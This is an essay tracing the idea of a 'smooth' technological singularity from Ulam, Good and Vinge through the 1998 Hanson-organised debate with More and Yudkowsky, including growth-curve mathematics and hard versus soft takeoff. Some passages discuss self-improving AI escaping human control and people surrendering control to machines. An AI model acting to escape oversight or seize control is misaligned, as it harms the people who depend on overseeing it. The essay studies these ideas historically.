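# The idea that a technological singularity looks smooth from the inside: its history from Vinge to today's AI executives

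## What a singularity is, and three things "smooth" can mean

A technological singularity is a supposed period in which technology, usually greater-than-human intelligence, changes the world so fast or so deeply that earlier expectations fail. The word suggests a break in history, but some writers who expect a singularity think the break depends on where one stands. In their view, it looks like a wall or a cliff from a distance, but the people inside it would go from one day to the next much as people do now, with no moment when the old world stopped and the new one began.

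That claim has several kinds of opponents. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the whole idea, defines a singularity as "a fundamental discontinuity in human history", which makes a smooth one a contradiction in terms. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge allowed in *The Singularity* (1993) that the old rules might disappear "in the blink of an eye". In a 1998 email debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues, Damien Sullivan argued instead that the singularity has already happened or is under way, because language, money, writing and law already let people combine into firms that build things no single person fully understands, such as a Boeing 747. If Sullivan is right, the smoothness claim is true but rather trivial, because it describes a change that most people would never have thought to call a singularity.

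Much of the disagreement arises because people use the word "singularity" to mean different things. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature. They include simple acceleration, a shift to a new form of organisation, a crisis that grows out of rising complexity, and a rate of progress that reaches infinity, which few people, if any, think plausible.

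### Ulam, Good and Bostrom

The usual starting point is a sentence in *John von Neumann*, a memorial essay by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) about his friend of twenty-five years, who had died the year before. Ulam recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live. To the two men it looked as if humanity were nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

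This is thin evidence for what von Neumann believed. Ulam was paraphrasing from memory, and he does not say when the conversation took place or which of them chose the word "singularity". The remark does not mention machine intelligence, and Vinge took it to be about ordinary progress. Von Neumann's 1955 Fortune essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*, focuses on an industrial revolution that was running out of geographical and political room. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term that both mathematicians would have known, for a point near which a function takes almost every possible value infinitely often. Ulam does not record whether either of them meant it that way. He does write of an "appearance", meaning that the singularity is what the trend looks like from the present. Hardly anyone disputes that half of the smoothness claim.

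The statistician I. J. Good (1966) brought machine intelligence into the discussion, in a paper that later writers usually date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design machines better than itself, those machines could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

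His argument is that machines would keep improving, but it doesn't specify how fast. Suppose that each generation of machines is twice as capable as the one before. If every generation needs a year to design the next, capability doubles yearly. If each design job takes half as long as the previous one (a year, then six months, then three), infinitely many generations fit into two years. If better machines are harder to design, the intervals may lengthen and the explosion may die out. Good's premises are compatible with any of these outcomes, which would be very different for people living alongside the machines.

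By the 1990s "the singularity" could mean Ulam's acceleration, Good's explosion, or the date beyond which forecasters can see nothing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished these meanings in 1998. He was one of thirteen people who responded when the economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, asked for comments on Vinge's essay. He called them Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability. Verticality means progress becomes so fast that its graph is almost vertical. Superintelligence means minds much more capable than human ones come into being. Unpredictability means people beforehand cannot know what the world will be like afterwards.

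Bostrom thought Vinge seemed to believe all of this but hadn't made clear which parts belonged to the definition. Suppose progress went vertical and superintelligence arrived, but somebody had correctly foreseen the outcome. Would that mean there had been no singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge had misdescribed it? Bostrom considered this a question about words, worth settling so that people would stop talking past one another.

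The ideas can be separated. Bostrom imagined a world with molecular manufacturing but no superintelligence. Progress there would be very fast by present standards, but he would not call it a singularity, because people would still need years to design the complicated things that the new factories could make. Hanson's *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998) quotes a reply in which Vinge called Verticality "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence, so the claim that one would cause the other is a conjecture.

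Bostrom objected most to Unpredictability. It requires that nobody could know what will happen, not just that nobody knows now, and anyone who really believed that would have no reason to try to steer events. A year earlier, in *Re: Black Goo*, a message to an online discussion list, Bostrom (1997) had pointed out that a singularity defined by failed predictions is relative to an observer at a particular time. It disappears for anyone who manages one meaningful forecast, even if machines are improving themselves at enormous speed. He suggested calling that idea "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the runaway self-improvement.

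### Two curves

Arguments about smoothness often start from a chart, where two kinds of runaway growth look much alike. An exponential has a constant doubling time. Something that doubles every year is always 1,024 times as large as it was ten years earlier. If it starts at 1, it reaches 1,024 after ten years, about 1.05 million after twenty and about 1.07 billion after thirty.

If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, a chart of its first ten years, with the top set at 1,024, shows a line that stays near the bottom, bends upwards around year seven and ends in a steep climb. A chart of years ten to twenty, with the top set at 1,048,576, looks identical, except that the bend is at year seventeen. The bend, often called the knee of the curve, is there only because of where the chart stops. People in year seven and people in year seventeen both see a flat past and a steep climb ahead,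 and each group has just seen one year add as much as had accumulated in all the years before.

A hyperbola's doubling time keeps shrinking. Take y = 1/(T − t), where t is the date and T is some fixed date in the future. Ten years before T, y is 1/10. It reaches 1/5 when five years remain, so the first doubling takes 5 years. The next takes 2.5 years, and the one after that 1.25. After ten doublings less than four days remain, and after twenty, about five minutes. At T itself the formula requires division by zero. That date stands out at any scale, because the doubling times shrink toward zero as it approaches.

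Both curves come from one equation. Sandberg writes the growth of knowledge X as X′ = gX^φ, where X′ is the speed at which X grows and g and φ are constants. When φ is 1, the speed is proportional to X and the curve is exponential. When φ is even slightly greater than 1, the speed rises more than in proportion to X, and X reaches infinity at a finite date. The hyperbola above is the case where φ = 2 and g = 1.

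Fairly modest assumptions can lead to hyperbolic growth. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer that Sandberg describes, output depends on technology and labour, and population adjusts until each person has just enough to live on. Technology improves at a rate proportional to both the number of people, since more people have more ideas, and the technology that already exists. Better technology feeds more people, who improve technology faster. Together, these relations make the population L grow at a rate proportional to its square, L′ = cL², and the solution is the hyperbola again.

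Nobody expects an infinite population, and the world's population stopped growing hyperbolically in the 1970s. Sandberg thinks such a formula can fit the years before the date at which it reaches infinity, but stop applying as that date approaches and some factor outside the model takes over. Vinge (2005) noted in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity fails, and that nothing there has to become infinite. Growth may also follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which starts like an exponential and levels off towards a ceiling. Some writers put the singularity at the curve's midpoint, where growth stops accelerating and starts to slow.

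None of these curves has a jump, and even the hyperbola is continuous at every moment before T. Proving that growth is continuous therefore does not rule out a special date. Proving that growth is exponential does, but people may still be unable to keep up, since a quantity that doubles every hour also grows exponentially.

Even a curve that isn't steep can surprise people. Sandberg describes a sketch by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low start. People are bad at telling apart degrees of intelligence far below their own, so for a long time they notice little. When the machines then cross the fairly narrow human range, the same steady progress looks like a leap.

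### The black-hole comparison

People often borrow from physics to explain how one event could look so different from outside and from inside. A notice for Extropy Online, the magazine that published the comments on Vinge, compared the singularity to a black hole so strong that no light falls on what lies beyond it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that humanity is past the "event horizon".

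An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole. No signal from inside it can reach an outside observer. Suppose a traveller falls towards one while a colleague watches from far away, and she sends him a flash of light every second by her own watch. As she gets closer, the stronger gravity makes the flashes reach him at longer and longer intervals, each one redder and dimmer than the last. The flash she sends as she crosses the horizon never reaches him, so he sees her slow down, hover and fade, but never cross. By her own watch, though, she reaches the horizon in a finite time and keeps falling.

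Whether she notices the crossing depends on the black hole's mass. Gravity pulls harder on her feet than on her head, which stretches her, and this stretching at the horizon decreases with the square of the mass. At the horizon of a black hole ten times as heavy as the Sun, the difference in pull across two metres is about twenty million times the gravity at the Earth's surface, and the stretching would kill her well before she got there. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way is about four million times as heavy as the Sun, and the difference at its horizon is only around a ten-thousandth of the Earth's gravity. She would feel nothing there, and no instrument in her cabin would register the boundary.

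In general relativity, the singularity lies at the black hole's centre, not at its horizon. The stretching grows without limit there, and nobody inside the horizon can avoid it. Although the traveller didn't notice crossing the horizon, no engine could save her after that. In the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, she would reach the singularity in about a minute.

The physics shows that a person can cross an irreversible boundary without noticing, but it gives no reason to think that life on the far side is mild. The analogy also fits the outside view badly. The distant colleague sees her slow down and fade, while people looking ahead to a technological singularity expect a sudden rush. He also watches her fall from a safe place, and no one can watch history from such a place. The outside observers of a technological singularity are people who live earlier and look forward, and some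 of them may live long enough to be inside it.

### Continuous, followable, unremarkable

A writer who calls a singularity smooth may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- A change is *continuous* if its curve has no jump, however steep the curve becomes.
- It is *followable* if the people in it can understand each step as it comes.
- It is *unremarkable* if daily life seems normal to the people in it.

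A change can be smooth in the sense that it is continuous, that people can follow it, or that life feels normal while it happens, and it can have two of these properties without the third. If rain upstream raises a river by five centimetres an hour, the rise is continuous, and anyone in a riverside town with the gauge readings and a map can work out when the water will reach the high street. Twenty hours later the river is a metre higher and has flooded people's homes, so the day is not normal. When the clocks go forward on a Sunday in spring, the time jumps by an hour, but everyone understands the change and by Tuesday nobody mentions it. The price of a plane ticket drifts up and down under the control of software that none of the passengers could explain. They cannot follow the change, but they book their holidays as usual.

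Almost any physical process is continuous if measured finely enough, so showing that a process is continuous tells us little. Even in an explosion, the pressure passes through every intermediate value, all within a few thousandths of a second. A claim of continuity is informative only if it includes a timescale, and the timescale that matters to the people affected is how long they need to learn and respond. On the hyperbola that begins ten years before T, the first doubling takes five years and the twentieth takes about five minutes.

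People may be able to follow a change they could not predict, just as a reader may fail to guess the ending of a detective story and still understand every page on reaching it. Bostrom's Unpredictability could therefore be true of a singularity that people understood perfectly well as it happened. This is probably the best argument for the smoothness claim, but it leaves open who does the understanding. The engineers behind Sullivan's airliner each understand part of it and together understand the whole, while the passengers do not understand it at all. An author who claims that "people" could follow a singularity should say which people, and how many.

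Anyone can report that daily life this week felt much like last week, but that report would be just as true if no singularity were under way.

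## Vernor Vinge's abrupt singularity and the gradual one he allowed for

People usually cite Vernor Vinge for the idea of an abrupt singularity. He told Blaschke in *Vernor Vinge* (2003) that he first used the word in its present sense on a panel at an AI conference in 1982. Most people quote the paper he gave at a NASA symposium in 1993. He qualified it in notes, talks and interviews over the next quarter of a century, and by 2008 he was allowing that the break might not matter much to people who grew smarter during it.

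### How the 1993 essay reaches a sudden change

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, forecast that within thirty years people would have the means to create intelligence greater than their own. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising this for the past thirty years, so Vinge committed himself to dates. He would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways to get there:

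- Engineers build a computer that is "awake" and smarter than people.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as one superhuman intelligence.
- People work so intimately with computers that the combination counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

In the last two routes, the superhuman beings are people, or at least start out as people. Whether anyone could follow the singularity depends a good deal on which route comes first.

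Good had not said how fast his intelligence explosion would be, and Vinge tried to estimate its speed by comparison with evolution. An animal species often solves a new problem no faster than natural selection allows, because variants are tested in the real world, where most fail and the rest breed. A person can imagine an attempt, see that it would fail and think of another, all in an afternoon. Vinge thought this let people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines that ran such simulations much faster than a brain can would outpace people by a similar margin. Since they could also work on their own successors, each new generation should take less time to develop than the last.

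The comparison shows that one way of solving problems can be enormously faster than another, but it is weaker support for the claim that the steps keep getting shorter. Early humans were able to imagine and plan tens of thousands of years before any of them farmed, so a better kind of thinking does not by itself determine how soon the next advance follows.

Vinge expected the singularity to come faster than any technical revolution so far. He thought the trigger might surprise even the researchers, whom he imagined protesting that their earlier models had been catatonic and that they were only adjusting some parameters. He could only compare what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two) after that" to the rise of humankind, and he concluded that people would by then be living in the "Post-Human era". He gave no calculation for these intervals, which convey how fast he thought the change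 might be. He also mentioned a Greg Bear story in which the major changes take hours.

### The wall and the goldfish

Vinge thought science-fiction writers were the first to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their fantasies millions of years ahead. Now their most careful extrapolations led, in the near future, to something they could not describe, and even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to belong to beings smarter than the writers themselves.

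Vinge's wall is a limit on predicting the future. He told Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*, that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". He was more careful with Blaschke, saying that the world afterwards is unknowable "to people on our side of the singularity". That wording allows that someone on the other side could understand it well.

Vinge's best-known illustration, the goldfish, comes from a 1997 interview with Natasha Vita-More, which More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* quotes at length. Vinge said that if you brought Mark Twain forward to 1997 in a time machine, you could explain to him in a day or two how the world works, and he would probably love it. A goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless". People often attribute the illustration to the wrong text. ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are*, for example, quotes an article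 that conflates it with the 1993 essay, which does not mention a goldfish, though it does mention rabbits, robins, chimpanzees and a dog.

In this comparison, the speed of change hardly matters. Twain died in 1910, so he would face eighty-seven years of change all at once, yet he would cope. Goldfish lived through the same years one day at a time and understood none of the change. If superhuman minds are to people as people are to goldfish, a slower singularity would be no easier for people to understand unless they became smarter along the way.

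Whether people would be in the goldfish's position depends on how the new minds differ from theirs. In the essay, Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind that runs fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is qualitatively better. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would live through a year in about thirty-two seconds. People could never keep pace with it, but with enough time they could understand its work. To illustrate the strong kind, he asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. He admitted that most speculation assumed the weak kind, but he thought the strong kind was the better guide to life after the singularity. An analogy with dogs cannot establish, however, that some thoughts would be beyond any person even with patient explanation.

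### What people would notice beforehand

Vinge expected to see symptoms of the approaching singularity. Creative people outside science fiction would face the same difficulty as science fiction writers, and he had already heard comic-book writers worry about how to draw a spectacular effect once ordinary technology could produce everything visible. Automation would take over increasingly high-level jobs, leaving truly productive work to a shrinking elite, until the long-predicted technological unemployment finally came. Ideas would also spread faster. When he began writing, an idea could take decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he granted that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

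Vinge wrote that even the most radical ideas would quickly become commonplace. The idea of the singularity would loom larger over human affairs until everybody was used to it. "Yet when it finally happens it may still be a great surprise", he added. People can get used to the idea of an event and still be unprepared when it happens.

He also compared the approach of the singularity to a shock wave. When a blunt-nosed aircraft flies just faster than sound, the shock stands well ahead of it, and as the aircraft speeds up, the shock moves closer to the nose. In this analogy, people bring the singularity closer by accelerating, rather than moving at a steady pace towards a fixed date.

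So in the years before the singularity, work could be upended while the public finds each new advance rather ordinary. Vinge did not say that life would feel normal, and mass unemployment would hardly feel normal to the people losing their jobs. But if radical ideas become commonplace ever faster, a lack of astonishment is poor evidence of how far off the singularity is.

### Hard and soft takeoff

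The essay concentrates on a sudden singularity. In a September 1998 post, included in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Vinge distinguished between a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff, and a null case in which the singularity does not happen "or is not recognizable". He did not claim to have coined the two takeoff terms, and he used them without defining them, which suggests that readers of the list already knew them.

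Vinge thought AI carried a high chance of a hard takeoff, but that the takeoff would probably be very "gentle" if humanity and its networks grew into a single intelligence. An audience member at the 1982 conference had told him that this gentle version had happened centuries ago, and Damien Sullivan argued much the same in the 1998 debate. Vinge then ranked the outcomes by likelihood, though he remarked that it was foolish to bet. He put a "very hard takeoff" through fine-grained distributed systems, meaning huge numbers of small networked processors, first. No singularity at all came second, because programmers would never learn to manage the complexity of their software. The gentler routes through human beings tied for third, so in 1998 he allowed for a gradual singularity but did not expect one.

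Vinge defined the terms later, and not always in the same way. His 2003 notes appear in a reprint of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013). Other definitions come from his 2005 talk, a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), and *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (Think:Act Magazine, 2018).

| Source | Hard takeoff | Soft takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, notes of 2003 | A few hundred hours | Decades, perhaps more than a century |
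| Vinge, talk of 2005 | Perhaps less than 100 hours, with no obvious precursors | Years, perhaps with the beginning and end open to debate |
| Orban, interview of 2008 | About 100 hours, or even an afternoon | Not defined, though he discusses a transition that takes years |
| Think:Act Magazine, 2018 | A few months, or a few hours | Years or decades |

A five-year transition is soft by the 2005 definition but neither hard nor soft by the 2003 one. Both definitions draw the line because the speed of the transition affects whether people have time to plan. The worst case Vinge could imagine was an arms race between two states for superhuman power, in which the equivalent of decades of espionage took place in the last few hours and people surrendered all control to some very destructive goals. In 2005 he found plenty of reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff and very few about a hard one.

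Vinge told Orban that most of his friends who discussed the singularity found a hundred-hour takeoff unbelievable. He took it seriously for two reasons. First, Stone Age hunters changed their methods far faster than the animals around them could evolve a response, so something smarter than people might have a similar advantage over us. Second, he recalled that the Slammer computer worm had reached nearly every accessible target in the world within about twenty minutes. But the worm was spreading copies of a finished program, so its speed doesn't show how quickly a mind could redesign itself. Vinge himself claimed only "a small amount of support" from such cases.

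### Keeping up by growing smarter

If a slower transition alone cannot help people, the remaining hope is for people themselves to change. Vinge proposed raising human intelligence by joining people closely to computers, which he called intelligence amplification, or IA. He argued in 1993 that IA was probably easier to achieve than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. It was also already under way, since every improvement in people's access to information counted as IA, though most of the developers did not think of their work that way. He thought someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. His suggestions ranged from letting teams of people and computers into chess tournaments to wiring computers into nerves, where even 100 bits per second would be of great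 use to stroke patients.

If Vinge remembered correctly, the idea that such people would not experience a break is at least as old as his public use of the word "singularity". At the 1982 conference he met the roboticist Hans Moravec, who agreed with everything he said except the term. Moravec told him that for a participant the transition would be "a nice, smooth one", and added, "I intend to ride that curve". Vinge told this story to Orban 26 years later, and the published transcript was edited, so these may not be Moravec's exact words.

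In 2008 Vinge still viewed the singularity as a wall, and thought he held this view more strongly than most people. But he conceded that this "may be a moot point if, as we go there, we become smarter ourselves". Nobody would then have to understand a mind vastly beyond their own, because the next step would always be only slightly ahead of them.

That works only if people improve as fast as everything else. Suppose machines double in ability every month and people every year. Both improve smoothly, but people fall further behind every month. After a year, the machines are 4,096 times as capable as they were, and the people are twice as capable.

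In 2005 Vinge made the fairly modest claim that intelligence amplification (IA) might let researchers keep up with events as the runaway approached. This might not slow the transition, but it could give someone some thoughtful control over it. He hoped the internet would also bring in very large numbers of other thoughtful people.

Five years later, in notes for a talk at an AI conference, Vinge (2010) reported a bolder hope, that the singularity might be "as transparent and navigable as past technological revolutions" to someone who was becoming smarter and smarter. He wrote that many enthusiasts regarded IA as a safe and comforting path for this reason. Vinge presented this as other people's reasoning and went straight on to say why he was less comfortable.

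Vinge did not think extreme intelligence amplification (IA) would be especially safe if it came abruptly, because people are "naturally bloody-minded". In 2005 he had passed on a similar worry from his friend Mike Gannis, who said that people carry millions of years of "bloody baggage" in the backs of their brains, whereas engineers could design a machine without it. Gannis joked that the only person he would trust to become a god first was himself. The doubt goes back to the original essay, where Vinge (1993) had hoped that IA would turn out to be clearly safer and was disappointed. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". By 2005 he wanted to encourage public research, since nobody could ban secret military research, and to spread the benefits as widely as possible.

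Biology also limits the human side of any partnership with machines. However good the networks are, that side comes to a few billion people, while the machine side has much more room to grow. In 2010 Vinge thought that people with near-term enhancements could keep up with "early events" and perhaps influence them, but he did not promise the same for later ones. Watching the other routes (AI, networks and tiny embedded processors) advance together from year to year gave him the feeling of "not a trend, but an avalanche", and he complained that enthusiasts had concentrated on possibilities centred on human beings.

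Vinge's oldest doubt was whether someone who changed gradually would still be the same person at the end. He told Kelly, then executive editor of Wired, that if you became a million or a billion times bigger than you are now, the new creature would resemble you about as much as you resemble the fertilised egg you came from. To Vinge that was beginning to sound like death. When Kelly said it sounded like birth, Vinge answered, "Yeah, but it's the end of Kevin Kelly". He compared a person's essence to a thimble of indigo dye. A bathtub of water with the dye in it is still pretty blue, and some blue is still visible when the bathtub is poured into a swimming pool, but by the end of time the dye is like a thimbleful in the Atlantic. No single pouring removes the colour. Similarly, Moravec could follow his curve and understand every stage of it, and still there might be nobody at the end whom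 he would recognise as himself.

### Whether the arrival would be obvious

A Gizmodo interview from the early 2010s is headlined "Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens it will be 'very obvious'". The phrase "very obvious" does not appear in the printed answers. It probably comes from a separate video, mentioned in the article, in which Vinge took three questions about the singularity. The quotation alone does not show whether he meant every kind of singularity or only a fast one.

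Vinge's other remarks suggest that whether people would notice a singularity depends on its speed. He said in 2005 that a takeoff of a hundred hours would resemble a natural disaster more than a social change. Nobody would overlook such an event. *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Brand's summary of a 2007 talk by Vinge, describes machines soaring past human capacity "with shocking suddenness", though the wording may be Brand's. In a soft takeoff, people might argue about when it began and ended, as historians do about the Industrial Revolution. Vinge had also written in 1998 that intelligence amplification "can sneak up on us" out of research that did not look relevant. People can also notice a change without understanding it, as a goldfish can tell that something is happening when somebody picks up its tank.

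Vinge had already imagined people who lived close to the event in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). *Murder in deep time* (Walton, 2009) explains that the characters own devices that enclose a space in a mirrored sphere and stop time inside it. Everybody outside the spheres vanished in the singularity, and those inside came out later to an almost empty Earth. They had entered the spheres at different dates, with different levels of technology, and they resent one another for it. *Introduction*, an academic chapter, adds that the survivors wake after fifty million years and each have a theory about what they call the "Extinction". None of them saw it, so even those from the last years before it can only guess.

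A reader's comment under Walton's review recalls two couples from shortly before the end. The first expected an apocalypse and spent their life savings on the most advanced equipment they could buy. The second left a few months later with supplies from the neighbourhood store, as if going camping for the weekend, and their equipment was vastly better. The commenter says they probably have some details wrong after so many years, so this is weak evidence for what Vinge wrote. If the memory is roughly right, Vinge pictured people shopping as usual while technological progress was nearly vertical.

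### Which smoothness he denied

Vinge did not deny that the curve is continuous. He based his dates on what the essay calls an "amazingly steady curve" in computer hardware. In *Talk for USENIX'05*, Vinge (2005) described the hardware side of the singularity as exponential growth that continues until it creates humanity's successors. Even a takeoff that lasts an afternoon is abrupt only compared with the time people need to plan.

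Vinge denied that people who stay as they are could follow the transition, and he thought they could not follow strong superhumanity however slowly it arrived. He left open whether people who grow smarter could follow the transition, at least its early part. The same transition could therefore be smooth for some people and impossible to follow for others living at the same time. He told Orban that a segment of society might absorb immense changes and then move away from the rest, which he found "very unsettling" though not necessarily a disaster.

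Vinge gave little support to the idea that life would seem normal. In 2018 he told Think:Act Magazine that if networked sensors and devices spread everywhere, the physical world could become as volatile as the financial markets. The closest he came to describing an undisturbed life was in the best outcome he could imagine in 1993, where people who chose to remain unaltered would be treated kindly and perhaps even given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". Their days might feel ordinary because beings they could not understand had arranged it that way.

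## The 1998 replies to Vinge: a surge, and observers who do not stand still

By 1998 many people were talking about Vinge's singularity, but Hanson thought the conversations wandered too much to test the idea. In *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998), he explained that he had asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's own concept in up to 1,500 words each. Thirteen did, including Hanson. His list also included Good, Moravec and Kelly, who did not contribute. Vinge answered every comment, and the discussion then continued for two weeks on the Extropians list, an email forum for people who hoped technology would help humanity overcome its biological limits.

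Vinge was used to people doubting that a machine could ever match a human mind, but he remarked in his reply that the 1998 critics objected more often to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Most of them accepted that such minds were possible and argued about what their arrival would be like. One contributor, Peter McCluskey, thought the idea usefully jolted people out of expecting progress in a straight line, but that the word "singularity" led the more apocalyptic among them to expect a square wave, a line that jumps from one level to another. Vinge agreed that the name was misleading.

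In 2013, *The Transhumanist Reader* reprinted only eight of the comments from Hanson's collection. It left out Damien Sullivan's, which has the clearest argument that people could follow a singularity, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's, which has the strongest case for a sudden one.

### More's surge

The philosopher Max More doubted two assumptions in Vinge's account. One was that superintelligence would quickly follow human-level machine intelligence. More pointed out that cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence and had not used it to make themselves smarter. A machine that thought like a person but much faster would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. People can also make up for slow thinking by dividing a problem among many researchers. He thought large improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

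The other assumption was that everything would change within weeks of superintelligence arriving. More's response to this is his most important argument for smoothness: "Even if superintelligence appears discontinuously, the effects on the world will be continuous." A superintelligence that wanted to change the world would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and it would mostly have to work at their pace. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work around the machines. He concluded, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity".

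More's claim of continuity has a timescale, since he thought the old rules would survive for years. It depends on the obstacles to rapid change he described, and he allowed one exception. If advanced robotics and nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) came before superintelligence, physical change need not take long. Replying to Anders Sandberg, Vinge suggested another way those obstacles might be overcome. He predicted that new technologies would be so superior and so easy to install that their owners' rivals would have to adopt them, however much those rivals had invested in the old ones. He also warned that arguments about economic limits would have to consider "just who (or what)" was getting the return. A firm run by machines for other machines might not need to wait for humans to make purchasing decisions.

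More later took that possibility into account. In the exchange *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), he called psychology and culture "future shock absorbers", but he expected them to stop slowing progress once people could understand and adjust their own thoughts and emotions. Forecasts based on computing trends might therefore overstate progress at first and understate it at the end, as practice caught up with technology. The surge would then be steepest when people had the least experience of anything like it.

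A lag between invention and use could still leave society under strain. In an email debate with colleagues, Hal Finney imagined ideas leaving laboratories much faster than society could absorb them. Some people would push ahead, some would hang back, and others would try to hold society together, a strain he called "social shear". Hanson answered that economies had always had more ideas than they could use. He was probably right about the past, but the strain depends on the size of the backlog and on how unequally people deal with it.

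### One-time gains, and fog in place of a wall

In his own comment, Hanson argued against the idea that smarter minds must produce still smarter ones at an increasing rate. He wrote that some people picture an engineer who redesigns herself to be 1 per cent smarter, and then does it again a little faster. They assume that each redesign is as hard as the last.

Suppose the first redesign takes her a week and each one makes her 1 per cent faster. If the job never gets harder, she completes infinitely many redesigns within 101 weeks. If each redesign is 1 per cent harder than the last, every one takes a week, and her speed grows exponentially, by about two-thirds a year. If each is 2 per cent harder than the last, her speed grows almost linearly.

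Hanson thought the evidence suggested that improvements get harder to make. Teachers cover the most valuable ideas first, so each further year of school eventually adds less. Average scores on intelligence tests had risen at a steady rate over the twentieth century. Computers had made chip designers more capable, but chips were not improving any faster, because designing them had also become harder.

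Hanson also distinguished a higher level of output from a higher rate of growth. If an economy grows by 3 per cent a year and smarter workers suddenly raise its output by half, it can keep growing at 3 per cent from the new level. This is a good objection to runaway growth, but it doesn't show that change would be continuous, because a sudden one-time gain is still a jump. Hanson did expect spurts of growth if people could copy their minds into computers and make easy improvements to the copies.

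On unknowability, Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all. People can, and they also have sciences of language, logic and computation that apply to many possible minds. A group can also understand things too complicated for any one member. Hanson therefore thought that our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual" rather than ending at a wall. If he is right, foresight does not end at a particular date, and people could probably understand a good deal about minds more capable than their own. But his argument concerns what someone could eventually explain to people, and does not show that they would have time to take in the explanation.

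Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still leaned intuitively towards the strong version of unknowability, but he was happy to defend a milder one, that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different and less knowable than before. He had even come to find it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a person's. Such a being might resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition, who makes decisions without being aware of the vast amount of work behind them.

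The remaining dispute was about timing. On the earliest day of the open discussion included in the selection, Hanson complained that Vinge expected to happen within a few years what most people would accept only over a billion years. He read Vinge as believing that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking get faster. Hanson objected that economic growth had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran no faster, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much effect on growth. Finney replied that computers might have to pass some threshold before they made a difference.

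Hanson estimated that even if total computing power came to drive the economy, the economy might double only every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge. At that rate the economy would be 32 times as large after a decade, and although the growth would be continuous, few people would find the decade ordinary.

Vinge responded with a list of scenarios but no new argument for a fast transition. Hanson wrote "O.K. Uncle" and concluded that Vinge's dramatic opinions about speed were not part of his concept and that Vinge would not defend them.

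### Yudkowsky's slow stage and fast stage

Hanson said the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth came from Yudkowsky. In his comment for the collection, Yudkowsky divided the singularity into two stages. The first, Horizon, begins when somebody becomes more than human in at least one respect. Progress accelerates, wealth rises unevenly, "social fabrics rupture", and new weapons threaten destruction far worse than nuclear war. This stage can last a generation. Then somebody writes a "seed AI", a program able to improve its own design, and the second stage, Transcend, may take a fraction of a second.

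Life in the first stage would be remarkable, but it could be continuous, and people could perhaps follow it. Nobody could follow the second stage as it happened. If Yudkowsky was right, people in the first stage might truthfully report that they were keeping up, but they could not infer from this what would come next.

He explained the mechanism in a longer answer to More, *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998). A program's intelligence depends on its computing power and how efficiently it uses it. In the short run computing power is limited, but a more intelligent program can rewrite its code to be more efficient, which makes it more intelligent again. The process keeps going if each gain leads to another at least as large. If each gain is only 80 per cent as large as the one before, a first gain of 1 leads to a total gain of 5 and the process stalls.

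Yudkowsky expected the program to stall until it understood its own architecture (the overall plan of its parts), and then to improve very quickly. He predicted "a bottleneck followed by a sharp snap upwards, rather than a steady increase". He called this an educated guess and conceded several times that More could be right. He suggested that human-level intelligence might be a bottleneck for machines too, since nearly all humans have roughly the same intelligence, but he thought machines would break through it within ten years.

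This answers More's first doubt better than his second. A program that rewrites itself quickly still needs fast machinery to change the physical world quickly. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to provide that machinery, but told the list that he was no authority on the subject and was relying on the assurances of Eric Drexler, its best-known advocate. More had made an exception for that case. Much of their disagreement about smoothness was therefore about how soon the machinery would exist.

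Hanson criticized Yudkowsky's illustration in which computers take over the work of making computers faster, so that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. He objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the doubling time of computer hardware, and that no one would expect twice as many hardware researchers to halve that time. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only to illustrate positive feedback. The two debated the speed of takeoff again in 2008.

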